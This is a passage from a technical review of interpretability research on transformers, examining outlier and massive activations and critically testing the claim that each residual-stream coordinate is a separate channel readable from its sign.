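| OrthoAdam | modified | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

For most tokens, changing the optimiser produced nearly all of the reduction in kurtosis. Reducing it for the first token, which attracts a lot of attention in these models, required both changes. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced the first token's kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 with no loss in performance.

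Giving each coordinate its own gain may also cause outliers, even without Adam's usual preference for the axes. In shorter training runs with the modified softmax, Kaul and colleagues found that OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 when all coordinates shared one gain, but 380.9 when each had its own. This doesn't contradict Elhage and colleagues, who removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and showed that outliers can still arise. Standard vision transformers have a separate gain for each coordinate, so changing the optimiser might not be enough to prevent outliers there.

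No comparable experiment on vision transformers has isolated the optimiser's effect. The nearest evidence is in *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026), which compares CLIP with two later image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Extreme activations became larger from each model to the next, and *S2D* attributes this to longer training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. But the models also differ in other ways. The measurements also come from inside the MLP layers, where the basis is privileged regardless of the optimiser, so they don't show whether AdamW favours coordinates of the residual stream.

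### Massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* looked for extreme values in the residual stream itself. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, but only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, while the median activation has a size of about 0.2.

The large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 also have massive activations, fewer than four per image in the layer examined. They always occur in the same few coordinates, but the patches that contain them vary by image. They appear only in later layers, and in DINOv2 they are gone by the final output. The smallest DINOv2 model doesn't have them. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, they occur in only one of the four registers, which fits the evidence that registers take over the role of high-norm patches.

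Sun and colleagues then changed the two largest massive activations in CLIP ViT-L at layer 13, where they first appear. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that layer outputs about 263,000 numbers, and they changed only these two. In LLaMA2-7B, they changed four. The table gives percentage accuracy, on ImageNet for CLIP and averaged over five language tasks for LLaMA2-7B.

| Massive activations | CLIP ViT-L | LLaMA2-7B |
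|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.5 | 68.95 |
| Set to zero | 59.8 | 36.75 |
| Set to their average | 75.5 | 68.94 |

The network needs these values to be large, but they don't have to differ between images, so they can carry almost no information about the particular image. A coordinate that is 50 for every image carries zero bits about which image the network is processing, while one that is +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest carries one bit. Setting the first to zero may still do far more damage than setting the second to zero, because later layers were trained with the first at 50.

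LayerNorm adds to the damage, because removing a huge value makes all the other coordinates larger after normalisation. In language models, the huge values dominate the normalised vector so strongly that the tokens containing them have nearly the same keys and values for every input and, like registers, provide attention with a constant.

A value can be nearly constant relative to its size and still be informative. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, which is only about 6 per cent of its average but hundreds of times the size of an ordinary activation. That variation could hold a good deal of information. Removing it had no effect on accuracy, which is better evidence that the value is uninformative.

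Sun and colleagues replaced the values of the massive activations but not their positions, so which patches had them still varied with the image and could still have carried information about it. The massive activations in CLIP were also in patch tokens, so the result doesn't directly describe the coordinates of the CLS token.

### Coordinates that are large in every token

Some coordinates are large in nearly all tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these "outlier features" in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the next larger model, none of which had massive activations. Coordinate 927 in the large version of MAE, a vision model with no massive activations, is another example.

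Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, tested whether a ViT-Base/16 depends on such coordinates. They identified two candidates, 759 and 187, by looking for unusually large LayerNorm parameters across the layers. To disable a coordinate, they set its LayerNorm gain and offset to zero. In a vision transformer, this stops the layer after the LayerNorm from reading the coordinate but leaves its value in the residual stream. The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100.

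| Disabled coordinates | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| One at random | 98.6 | 92.5 |
| 759 | 98.6 | 92.3 |
| 187 | 98.6 | 90.5 |
| Two at random | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| 759 and 187 | 98.5 | 84.9 |

With 100 classes, disabling each coordinate separately lowers performance by 0.2 and 2.0 points, but disabling both lowers it by 7.6 points. One coordinate can apparently make up for much of the loss of the other, so their effects are not independent. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the 10-class task is too easy to show the damage.

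These results show that the two coordinates are necessary, but not that they carry information about the image. Setting both gain and offset to zero removes any constant that a coordinate supplies, as well as its variation. A better test would set only the gain to zero and set the offset to the coordinate's average value after LayerNorm. Later layers would then receive the usual constant but no information about the image from these coordinates. If accuracy returned to about 92.5 per cent, the coordinates would be acting like massive activations.

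A large coordinate can also carry very general information. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of two outlier coordinates in BERT was related to how common a word was in the training text. Similarly, the large DINOv2 coordinate that is high in patch tokens and almost zero in the CLS token distinguishes the two kinds of token, but this doesn't help identify what is in the picture.

*DINOv3* (2025), the report on the successor to DINOv2, describes a few coordinates that are very large across patches and images. The final LayerNorm scales them down. For its segmentation tests, *DINOv3* uses the patch tokens after this LayerNorm and also applies batch normalisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average over many patches and divides by its spread. Subtracting the average removes the constant part of a coordinate, however large.

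### A contrast in diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise from a grid of patch tokens in many steps. They have no CLS token to collect a summary, and their extreme values follow a different pattern. Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, ranked the coordinates by average size and measured how much each one varies between patches. They found that coordinate 676 is extremely large in every patch in Stable Diffusion 3.5, as are coordinates 154 and 1446 in Flux, another image generator.

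| Rank of the coordinate | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 40.66 ± 3.99 |
| 2nd | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −31.62 ± 8.50 |
| 10th | −0.18 ± 2.36 | −0.41 ± 3.16 |
| 20th | −0.25 ± 2.07 | 0.49 ± 2.92 |

Gan and colleagues conclude that massive activations hold little local information, because these activations vary little relative to their average. This argument is convincing for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the largest coordinate also varies less than the others in absolute terms. It is less convincing for Flux, whose two largest coordinates vary more than the 10th and 20th largest.

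The architecture may help produce these coordinates. A diffusion transformer uses the text prompt and the current step to compute a multiplier for each coordinate, and applies it to each layer's output. The massive activations occur in the coordinates with the largest multipliers.

Later studies disagree about what these coordinates do. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that disrupting them damages fine detail but has little effect on what the image shows. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, argue that the coordinates carry much of the image's meaning. For each layer of a newer Flux model, they selected the 12 coordinates with the largest averages and used only those to divide the patches into two groups. At the best layer, the overlap between one group and the main subject was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about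 0.2 for the 12 coordinates with the smallest averages, with 12 random coordinates in between. Copying the top 12 from one image's generation into another's also moved the result towards the first image's prompt.

The disagreement may come partly from how many coordinates count as massive. In the Flux model that Gan and colleagues measured, only two coordinates stand out, and the 10th averages only −0.41. A set of 12 could therefore consist mostly of ordinary coordinates that vary a lot from patch to patch. The copying experiment also changed coordinates in the text-prompt tokens, which could explain some of the shift. Repeating both tests with only the one or two extreme coordinates would show whether those carry the content.

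### The same coordinates in the weights

If training favours certain coordinates, they should also stand out in the weights, which don't depend on the input. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined the attention layers of 11 language models, including BERT. For each residual-stream coordinate, they measured the overall size of the weights that read from it or write to it. They flagged a coordinate if this size was more than four standard deviations above the average, and called it persistent if it was flagged in at least three layers.

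BERT had 11 persistent coordinates out of 768, and LLaMA2-7B had 54 out of 4,096. If the sizes were normally distributed, only about one coordinate would be flagged for every 40 of BERT's matrices, so the same coordinate would hardly ever be flagged again by chance.

Several of these coordinates are the ones that other researchers had found by different methods:

| Model | Coordinate | Where it stands out in the weights | Earlier finding |
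|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 381 | keys in 8 of 12 layers, queries in 7 | disabling it lowers accuracy on a language task from 84.5 to 73.2% |
| BERT | 308 | attention output in 8 of 12 layers | disabling it lowers accuracy on the same task to 81.4% |
| RoBERTa | 588 | attention output in all 12 layers | outlier coordinate |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2533 | queries in all 32 layers | massive activations |

This agreement is strong evidence that a few coordinates have a lasting special role in these language models. Dewage and colleagues go further and describe them as candidate "privileged communication channels". Large weights don't establish that, because a channel has to carry information that changes with the input, and large weights can also carry a value that is the same for every input.

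The size of the weights can be misleading as well, because a layer multiplies each coordinate by its normalising gain before applying the query, key and value matrices. A gain of 0.1 with a weight of 10 has the same effect as a gain of 1 with a weight of 1, but only the first would look unusual in the matrix. Merging the gains into these matrices before measuring the weights would remove this ambiguity. Dewage and colleagues tested the effects of removing unusually large individual weights or components that combine many coordinates, but these experiments don't show what any one persistent coordinate does.

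## The view that every coordinate is a separate channel

Dewage and colleagues proposed a few dozen coordinates as candidate channels. Nalagatla and colleagues make a similar claim for every coordinate. They argue that one can read a residual stream one coordinate at a time, without first training anything to find the right directions. In their account, a coordinate's sign carries the content and its size carries the strength, and a concept is a set of coordinates whose signs agree. They call the method Bag of Dims because it treats a vector as a loose collection of dimensions.

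Such a method only makes sense if the axes matter, because rotating a vector can change the signs of its coordinates. For example, the fur-and-wheels vector (2.83, 1.41) becomes (3, −1) when rotated, so its second coordinate changes from positive to negative. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the axes of language models with random rotations and found that the axes matter to some extent.

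### Reading a concept from signs

The method starts with a set of examples of a concept, such as photographs of cats, and a comparison set. Let $p_d^+$ be the share of cat photographs for which coordinate $d$ is positive, and $p_d^-$ the same share in the comparison set. The coordinate's score is

$$\mathrm{Score}_d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_d^+ - p_d^-|}{2}$$

This equals the AUROC of a detector that uses only that one sign. Because of the absolute value, either a positive or a negative sign can mark the concept.

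The method keeps the set $\mathcal{T}_c$ of coordinates that score at least 0.75 for concept $c$, and records the expected sign $\pi_{c,d}$ of each. A new image $t$ with signs $s_{t,d}$ then gets the share of kept coordinates that match:

$$a_c(t) = \frac{\text{number of } d \text{ in } \mathcal{T}_c \text{ with } s_{t,d}=\pi_{c,d}}{\text{number of } d \text{ in } \mathcal{T}_c}$$

Here is an invented example with five coordinates and a new photograph whose values are (2.1, −0.3, −1.7, 0.9, −0.2).

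| Coordinate | Positive in cats | Positive in others | Score | Expected sign | New photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0.75 | + | + (match) |
| 2 | 85% | 30% | 0.775 | + | − (no match) |
| 3 | 20% | 75% | 0.775 | − | − (match) |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 0.525 | not used | + |
| 5 | 10% | 65% | 0.775 | − | − (match) |

Three of the four kept coordinates match, so the photograph scores 0.75 for "cat". The values −0.3 and −1.7 count equally, because the method ignores size.

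Counting matches works best when the coordinates' errors are independent. Suppose five coordinates each match in 80 per cent of cats and 30 per cent of other images, which gives each an AUROC of 0.75. If their errors are independent, the number of matches has an AUROC of 0.95. If all five always matched or failed to match together, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, because the other four would add no information to the first.

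### What the signs of the CLS token reveal

For the vision experiments, Nalagatla and colleagues took the CLS token after the last block for 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared DINOv2-Base, trained without labels, with a supervised ViT-Base of the same size. For each of twelve broad classes, the table gives the best score of any single coordinate and, in brackets, the number of coordinates that scored above 0.70.

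| Class | Images | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primate | 18 | 0.819 (30) | 0.808 (107) |
| Cat | 13 | 0.780 (26) | 0.807 (48) |
| Insect | 20 | 0.760 (6) | 0.779 (36) |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 (2) | 0.729 (6) |
| Fish | 16 | 0.741 (10) | 0.765 (39) |
| Flower | 11 | 0.736 (9) | 0.759 (29) |
| Musical instrument | 20 | 0.721 (5) | 0.802 (14) |
| Reptile | 34 | 0.719 (1) | 0.748 (12) |
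| Bird | 38 | 0.701 (1) | 0.744 (8) |
| Food | 46 | 0.697 (0) | 0.679 (0) |
| Vehicle | 33 | 0.667 (0) | 0.737 (3) |
| Dog | 118 | 0.666 (0) | 0.758 (8) |

DINOv2 exceeds 0.70 for nine of the twelve classes, and the supervised model does so for eleven. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the organisation exists without labels and that supervision sharpens it. The two models were trained on different image datasets, so labels may not explain the whole difference.

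A threshold of 0.70 is lenient for the smallest classes. If the 768 signs were fair coin tosses, about nine would pass it for the 11 flower images, the same number that pass in DINOv2. Chance can't explain the result for the 118 dog images in the supervised model, where eight coordinates pass. In a separate test at layer 11, all twelve classes passed in both models and scored higher than most randomly chosen groups of images. The same concepts were readable from the signs of the keys and values that attention computes, so multiplying by the key and value matrices does not destroy the pattern.

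Counting matches over 50 coordinates separated animals from everything else with an AUROC of 0.831 in DINOv2 and 0.977 in the supervised model. Nalagatla and colleagues do not say whether they tested the 50 coordinates on different images from those used to choose them. This matters for the lower figure because picking the best 50 of 768 random signs on 1,000 images, then testing on the same images, would give an AUROC of about 0.76.

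Another test uses all 768 signs, without selecting among them, and gives each image the label of the image whose signs differ from its own in the fewest places. The label correctly indicated whether the image showed an animal in 93 per cent of cases for DINOv2 and 96 per cent for the supervised model, compared with 60.2 per cent for always answering "not an animal". The signs of the CLS token's coordinates therefore hold a good deal of information about the image, even without the magnitudes.

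### Whether combinations of coordinates add anything

The argument for separate channels rests on two further measurements. One is the low mutual information mentioned earlier, which averaged 0.001 bits between the signs of two coordinates in both vision models. Only 0.1 per cent of the DINOv2 pairs exceeded 0.01 bits. If each sign is positive half the time, 0.001 bits means that two signs match in about 52 per cent of images instead of 50. Even independent signs would appear to share about 0.0007 bits in a sample of 1,000 images, so the measured average is close to what independent signs would give.

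Coordinates can share very little information and still agree about a concept, because most concepts are rare. Suppose two coordinates are each positive in 90 per cent of primate images and 50 per cent of all others. Primates appear in only 18 of the 1,000 images, so this common response adds less than 0.0001 bits to the information that the two signs share. We would therefore expect a tiny average if each concept affects its own set of coordinates, but we can also learn little about rare concepts from that average.

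The other measurement compares two trained probes. One is logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. The second is a small neural network with 128 hidden units, which can also respond to combinations, such as two coordinates having the same sign. In the earlier two-coordinate network, "blends in" was such a combination before the MLP computed it, so the neural network probe could have detected it at that point but logistic regression could not.

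| Model | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Base | 0.931 | 0.938 |
| Supervised ViT-Base | 0.978 | 0.978 |

Using combinations adds at most 0.007 to the AUROC. Logistic regression also reads along a direction, so the comparison tests whether combinations help, not whether the choice of axes matters. Assuming the probes were also trained to detect animals, the untrained count of 50 signs does about as well as a trained probe in the supervised model (0.977 against 0.978) but clearly worse in DINOv2 (0.831 against 0.931).

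Nalagatla and colleagues use these results to claim functional, not statistical, independence. This is more cautious than the paper's original claim. In its first version, *Bag of Dims* described the coordinates as independent binary registers and traced concepts to the MLP neurons that supposedly write them. The latest version adds two authors and new numbers for the language models, and it no longer claims to have found the neurons that write a concept. The vision scores are the same in both versions.

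### Pushing ViT-Base towards a chosen class

If signs carry content, setting them should change what the network does. For a target class, Nalagatla and colleagues take the signs of the 768 weights in that class's row of the final classifier. They call this pattern, $\tau_c$, the write target. Computing it requires no training or images, but it does require a classifier, so they could not test DINOv2 this way.

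They do not overwrite the residual stream with $\tau_c$. Instead, they change the numbers that enter attention's output matrix $W_O$, which then writes to the stream as usual. Each number $z_j$ multiplies one column of $W_O$, and they score the column by how well its signs agree with the target:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{d=1}^{768}\mathrm{sign}(W_O[d,j])\,\tau_c[d]$$

If 500 signs match and 268 do not, the score is 0.30. A strongly negative score is just as useful, because a negative $z_j$ reverses the column. The method picks the numbers with the largest scores in either direction, leaving out those that score about the same for every class. With $\rho_j$ as the sign of $s_j$, each selected number then changes as follows:

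$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \max(0,\ m-\rho_j z_j)\,\rho_j$$

The margin $m$ is a fixed fraction of the layer's largest activations. If the margin is 2 and the desired sign is positive, the intervention raises a value of −1 to 2 and leaves a value of 3 unchanged. It applies this rule in a series of layers.

On 40 photographs that did not show the target class, a strong enough push made ViT-Base choose the target every time. An equally strong push towards a target with the same signs in shuffled order never succeeded. Pushing towards one class never made another of the tested classes win, though close relatives such as "tiger" and "tiger cat" rose together. Pushing only the numbers that score alike for every class never worked. In the audio model, the full method also succeeded in 100 per cent of cases, but applying it to only one third of the layers succeeded in at most 8 per cent.

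This is good evidence that the order of the signs matters and that a large push in an arbitrary direction is not enough. But it fits equally well with the view that features are directions. If the weights in a classifier row are normally distributed, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 to the row, while a shuffled version of that vector has a similarity near zero. Pushing towards $\tau_c$ is therefore close to pushing along the class's own direction.

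### Coordinates for reading and for writing

Nalagatla and colleagues also claim that the coordinates that reveal a concept differ from those that produce it. They computed the rank correlation between how well each coordinate detects a class and its sign in the write target. In ViT-Base, the correlation was 0.02 in the early and middle layers and 0.44 after the last block. They attribute the rise to the classifier, which reads the final vector directly, so the coordinates that reveal a class have to match those that produce it at that point.

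As described, the measure has a weakness because it compares a strength that is never negative with a weight that can be positive or negative. Suppose ten coordinates mark a class strongly and the classifier relies on the same ten, five with positive weights and five with negative ones. The correlation would be about zero, although reading and writing use the same coordinates.

A second figure avoids this problem. The coordinates that matter most for writing detected their class with an average AUROC of only 0.54, barely above chance. But this comparison, too, pairs detection in an earlier layer with a classifier that reads the last one. In language models, Nalagatla reported that the sets of coordinates marking a concept at different layers hardly overlap (0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1). If the same is true of ViT-Base, the low figures may reflect a change with depth rather than the use of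 separate coordinates for reading and writing. A coordinate would then carry different concepts at different layers, which would also limit what "channel" can mean.

### Controls from language models

Two important controls exist only for language models. The first tests whether the patterns come from training. Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their search for 175 concepts, such as animals, metals and emotions, in three networks with random weights. A concept's best coordinate scored 0.60 to 0.68 on average, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. In two of the untrained networks, no concept reached 0.75, while in the third, 11 did. For vision and audio, the paper compares trained and untrained networks only in plots of all the coordinates across depth, which are less symmetrical for the trained networks.

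The other control tests whether language models use the signs. While a model processed text, the experimenters reversed the signs of the coordinates that mark a concept, kept their sizes, and recorded how the logits of words for that concept changed. Logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The table shows the results for colours.

| Model | Signs reversed | Signs forced to the expected value | Another concept's signs reversed | Random signs reversed |
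|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −11.81 | −2.68 | −0.17 | −3.24 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −24.27 | +2.12 | −1.45 | −4.12 |
| Mistral 7B | −6.99 | −0.74 | −0.41 | −1.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | −7.38 | −1.84 | −0.77 | −0.17 |

Reversing the concept's own signs has by far the largest effect in every model. Forcing the signs to their expected values has a much smaller effect, because most already match. Of the five concepts tested in each model, animals in Mistral and countries in Qwen3-32B did not respond clearly.

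The effect appeared only when the experimenters reversed about 200 to 500 coordinates together. Nalagatla explains this by comparing the signs to votes, where the rest outweigh a single changed sign. If 400 of a concept's 500 signs match, reversing one of the matching signs lowers the agreement only from 80 to 79.8 per cent, so a coordinate may have almost no influence by itself even if it can be read by itself.

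The column for another concept's signs leaves out the coordinates that the two concepts share, about 35 per cent of the total. When these were included, suppressing one concept also damaged the other, so the set of coordinates used by a concept is not exclusive to that concept.

### Capacity by combination

Superposition gains capacity from overlapping directions. Nalagatla and colleagues propose another source, which is the number of possible sign patterns. A pattern can require each coordinate to be positive, require it to be negative, or ignore it. That gives $3^D$ patterns for $D$ coordinates, less the one that ignores them all:

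$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\binom{D}{k}2^k = 3^D-1$$

Two coordinates allow 8 patterns, five allow 242, and the 768 of ViT-Base allow about $10^{366}$. In language models with 2,560 to 5,120 coordinates, a search without labels found between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts, depending on the model and the location searched. The count also depends on how similar two concepts must be before the method merges them.

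The formula counts the patterns available to a network, but not how many can be present in one vector. Each coordinate has only one sign at a time, so sign patterns also interfere when many concepts share coordinates. Suppose three concepts are present, their patterns cover the same coordinates, and their signs are unrelated. If every coordinate takes the sign that most of the three require, the vector matches each pattern in 75 per cent of places. With nine concepts the match falls to 64 per cent, where 50 per cent would be expected by chance. Patterns that use few coordinates overlap less, since two random sets of 50 coordinates out of 768 have only about three in common.

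To test how well sign reading works under real superposition, Nalagatla and colleagues trained the toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It compresses a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{x}$ into a few dimensions and rebuilds it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Elhage and colleagues had found, with 20 features and five dimensions, that as features become rarer they first share dimensions in pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions. The sign along the shared line then shows which of the two is active, so signs could plausibly identify many of the active features in such a network.

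In the table, overlap is the mean absolute cosine between the directions of stored features, and a feature counts as detected if its AUROC exceeds 0.7.

| Features offered | Dimensions | Features stored | Overlap | Detected from signs | Information shared by two signs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 16 | 0.333 | 16 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 0.333 | 16 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 0.345 | 15 | 0.043 |
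| 100 | 20 | 41 | 0.052 | 41 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 20 | 46 | 0.068 | 46 | 0.006 |

Reading only the signs of a vector's coordinates detected as many features as projecting the vector onto each feature's own direction. The coordinates' sizes still mattered for recovering how strong each feature was. With five dimensions, the network kept 63 to 70 per cent of the variance it normally explained when it rebuilt its input from signs alone. With 20 dimensions, it kept 44 to 56 per cent.

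Nalagatla and colleagues say that the test does not refute superposition, because signs are readable in a network that clearly has it. But they argue that real transformers are under less pressure to pack features together, because their coordinates share at most about 0.004 bits on average, far less than in the five-dimensional toy networks. The two larger toy networks weaken this argument, because their signs share only 0.006 bits and they still store 41 and 46 features in 20 dimensions.

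## What would distinguish isolated coordinates from readable ones

Signs can identify features even in toy networks whose features overlap, so a coordinate can be readable without being isolated. One way to judge the evidence for separate channels is to work out how a network's coordinates would behave if its content lay along arbitrary directions. A measurement supports separate channels only if its result would be different in that case.

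### Low mutual information

Suppose two coordinates follow a joint normal distribution with a small correlation $\rho$, and each is positive for half the images. Their signs agree with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so the signs share about $0.29\rho^2$ bits. The average of 0.001 bits that Nalagatla reports for both vision models thus corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The full values would share about 2.5 times as much information as the signs.

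Much of the 0.001 bits is probably the sampling error mentioned earlier. In a sample of $N$ images, independent signs appear to share an average of $1/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, which is about 0.0007 bits for 1,000 images. Nalagatla gives the usual formula for mutual information and mentions no correction for this error. The language-model figures use 25,600 tokens, which reduces the error to about 0.00003 bits if the tokens are independent. The averages for those models, between 0.0003 and 0.0036 bits, therefore seem to reflect real but weak dependence.

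Randomly oriented axes would also give low values. Let $D$ be the number of coordinates and $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ the effective number of dimensions in which the vectors vary. The effective number is 768 if the CLS vectors vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary along a single line. For random axes, the average squared correlation between two coordinates is about

$$\overline{\rho^2} \approx \frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{eff}}}-\frac{1}{D}$$

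The table shows what this predicts for 768 coordinates and 1,000 images, including the excess of 0.0007 bits.

| Effective dimensions | Typical correlation | Expected measurement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.0062 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0033 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| 768 | 0 | 0.0007 |

A published value of 0.001 could have been anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015 before rounding, so random axes would produce it for any effective number above about 250.

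Nalagatla replies to the superposition argument partly by pointing to the five-dimensional toy networks, whose signs share far more information. But greater width alone reduces the shared information. If the effective number of dimensions is 80 per cent of the total, random axes share about 0.015 bits in five dimensions and 0.0001 bits in 768, before any excess from sampling. It would be better to compare the stored axes with random axes in the same network. If the coordinates are separate channels, the stored axes should share less information than the random ones.

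### Reading from signs alone

The cosine similarity between a classifier row and its signs is about 0.80, which matches the expected value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ in any basis where the vector's coordinates are roughly normally distributed. Good performance from signs alone therefore shows that signs preserve most of a vector's direction, which they would also do along random axes.

Nalagatla tested this in language models by replacing the final vector with its signs before the output matrix predicts the next token. A second version kept only the signs of the 800 largest of the 2,560 coordinates. This version should be closer to the original vector than the one with all the signs, because a sign is an especially poor approximation of a value near zero. The table compares the expected similarity, assuming normally distributed values, with how often the top predicted token stayed the same over 200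 prompts.

| Model | Coordinates | Similarity, all signs | Similarity, 800 signs | Same choice, all signs | Same choice, 800 signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 52% | 64% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 42% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 65% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 36.5% | 50.5% |

Geometry alone predicts the improvement in the two narrower models but a slight loss in the two wider ones, where the choice nevertheless stayed the same more often. This is probably because the real values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the largest 800 make up more of the vector. This would suggest that the stored axes are special, since a random rotation makes the values close to normally distributed. But heavier tails concern the sizes of the coordinates and give no reason to think that each sign has its own meaning.

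Randomly reordering the signs almost always changed the prediction. This shows that their order matters, as the shuffled targets did in ViT-Base, but order would matter along any set of axes.

In another experiment, Nalagatla corrupted the representation of a prompt's subject in eight language models as they ran, then restored the original signs at one early layer while keeping the corrupted sizes. Restoring the signs at about 5 per cent of the network's depth recovered a median of 93 to 100 per cent of the lost probability of the correct answer. Random signs made the answer even less likely. Here too, a direction would behave in the same way. Even if the corrupted sizes are unrelated to the original ones, the restored vector has an expected similarity of about 0.64 to the original in any basis, and more if some of the sizes survive.

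### What trained probes can show

Logistic regression can read a feature along any direction, so its close match with the small neural network shows only that the features are linearly readable. If we rotate the vectors and retrain the regression with the usual penalty on the squared weights, its predictions do not change. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a network with one feature per coordinate from a rotated copy that spreads every feature over all the coordinates.

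Nalagatla also argues, from the probes' weights in language models, that the probes learn "axis-aligned voting". The analysis covers the 306 to 493 coordinates per concept that scored above 0.70. For 91 to 98 per cent of them, the sign of the weight matched the sign of the coordinate's own association with the concept. The rank correlation between the weights and the coordinates' signed scores was 0.77 to 0.82.

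This agreement would also arise without any alignment. In the earlier example, fur lies along (1, 1)/√2. A probe for fur gives both coordinates a positive weight, and both coordinates are higher when fur is present, so the signs agree even though the fur direction is as far from both axes as it can be. More generally, if the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated and vary by similar amounts, the best linear probe points roughly along the difference between the average vector with the concept and the average without it. Each weight then has the same sign as that coordinate's difference, whichever axes we use.

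A probe limited to a few coordinates would be more informative, because its performance depends on the choice of axes. For example, one could choose the best ten coordinates on one set of images and test them on another, then repeat this after randomly rotating the axes. If individual coordinates are dedicated to features, the original ten should perform clearly better.

### The best of 768 coordinates

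For small classes, some coordinates will score well by chance. A coordinate that is equally likely to be positive or negative has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the same sign in all 11 flower images. Among 768 such coordinates with independent signs, there is about a 53 per cent chance that at least one will, which gives a best score of 0.75. If none does, the best score is almost always about 0.70. The best coordinate for flowers scored 0.736 in DINOv2 and 0.759 in the supervised model.

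The number of coordinates above 0.70 is a better guide. The chance column in the table assumes that signs are independent and positive in exactly half the comparison images.

| Class | Images | Expected by chance | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 11 | 9.0 | 9 | 29 |
| Furniture | 12 | 4.9 | 2 | 6 |
| Cat | 13 | 2.6 | 26 | 48 |
| Fish | 16 | 0.4 | 10 | 39 |
| Primate | 18 | 0.1 | 30 | 107 |

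Furniture scores no better than chance in DINOv2 and barely better in the supervised model, while cats, fish and primates score far above chance in both. The chance column is probably too high, because real signs are often unbalanced, which makes high scores by chance rarer.

Nalagatla scores 100 random groups of the same size to estimate how high a score chance can produce. In the language models, where each group has 50 tokens, the 99th percentile of the best random score was between 0.642 and 0.692. A simple calculation that assumes independent, balanced signs gives about 0.66, so it seems realistic. For the vision models, the paper reports only whether each class beat the 95th percentile of the random groups, and it does so only for layer 11, but the scores it lists for each class come from the last layer.

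Coordinates that beat chance carry information about a class, but a class direction unrelated to the axes can also produce them. Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and every image of a class has an extra component of length 10.7 along one random direction. This component makes up about 13 per cent of the vector's squared length. Most coordinates shift only slightly, but the most affected of the 768 typically shifts by 1.28. If its sign was balanced before, it is now positive (or negative) in 90 per cent of the class, which gives a score of 0.70. With a longer component, many coordinates reach that score. The 107 coordinates that mark primates in the supervised model could therefore be dedicated to primates, or they could be the ones most affected by a direction that runs across all 768.

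The paper's comparison with untrained networks doesn't settle this either, because the coordinates would become more readable even if training created new directions without favouring any axes.

### Edits to hundreds of coordinates

Reversing the signs of 200 to 500 coordinates is a large intervention. In a vector of 2,560 coordinates of similar size, reversing one sign changes the vector by 4 per cent of its length, reversing 200 changes it by 56 per cent, and reversing 500 changes it by 88 per cent.

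If the reversed coordinates share a pattern, most of this change can lie along a single direction. Suppose 400 coordinates mark a concept, each has size 1, and 95 per cent have the expected sign. The vector's component along the pattern's direction is then (380 − 20)/√400 = 18. Reversing all 400 signs changes it to −18, while forcing them all to the expected sign raises it only to 20.

Nalagatla takes the contrast between these two edits as evidence that sign, not magnitude, is the causal variable. In this example, however, the first edit moves the vector by 36 units along the direction and the second by 2, so a network that read only the dot product would show the same contrast. Reversing one coordinate changes the component along the direction by 0.1, so it would also hardly change such a network's output.

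The paper's explanation is that the coordinates act as a coalition, in which the others outvote a single changed sign. To separate voting from reading along a direction, one could change the number of matching signs and keep the dot product constant. For example, suppose a concept expects five positive coordinates:

| Version | Coordinate values | Matching signs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 5.8 |
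| Edited | 6.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 1 of 5 | 5.8 |

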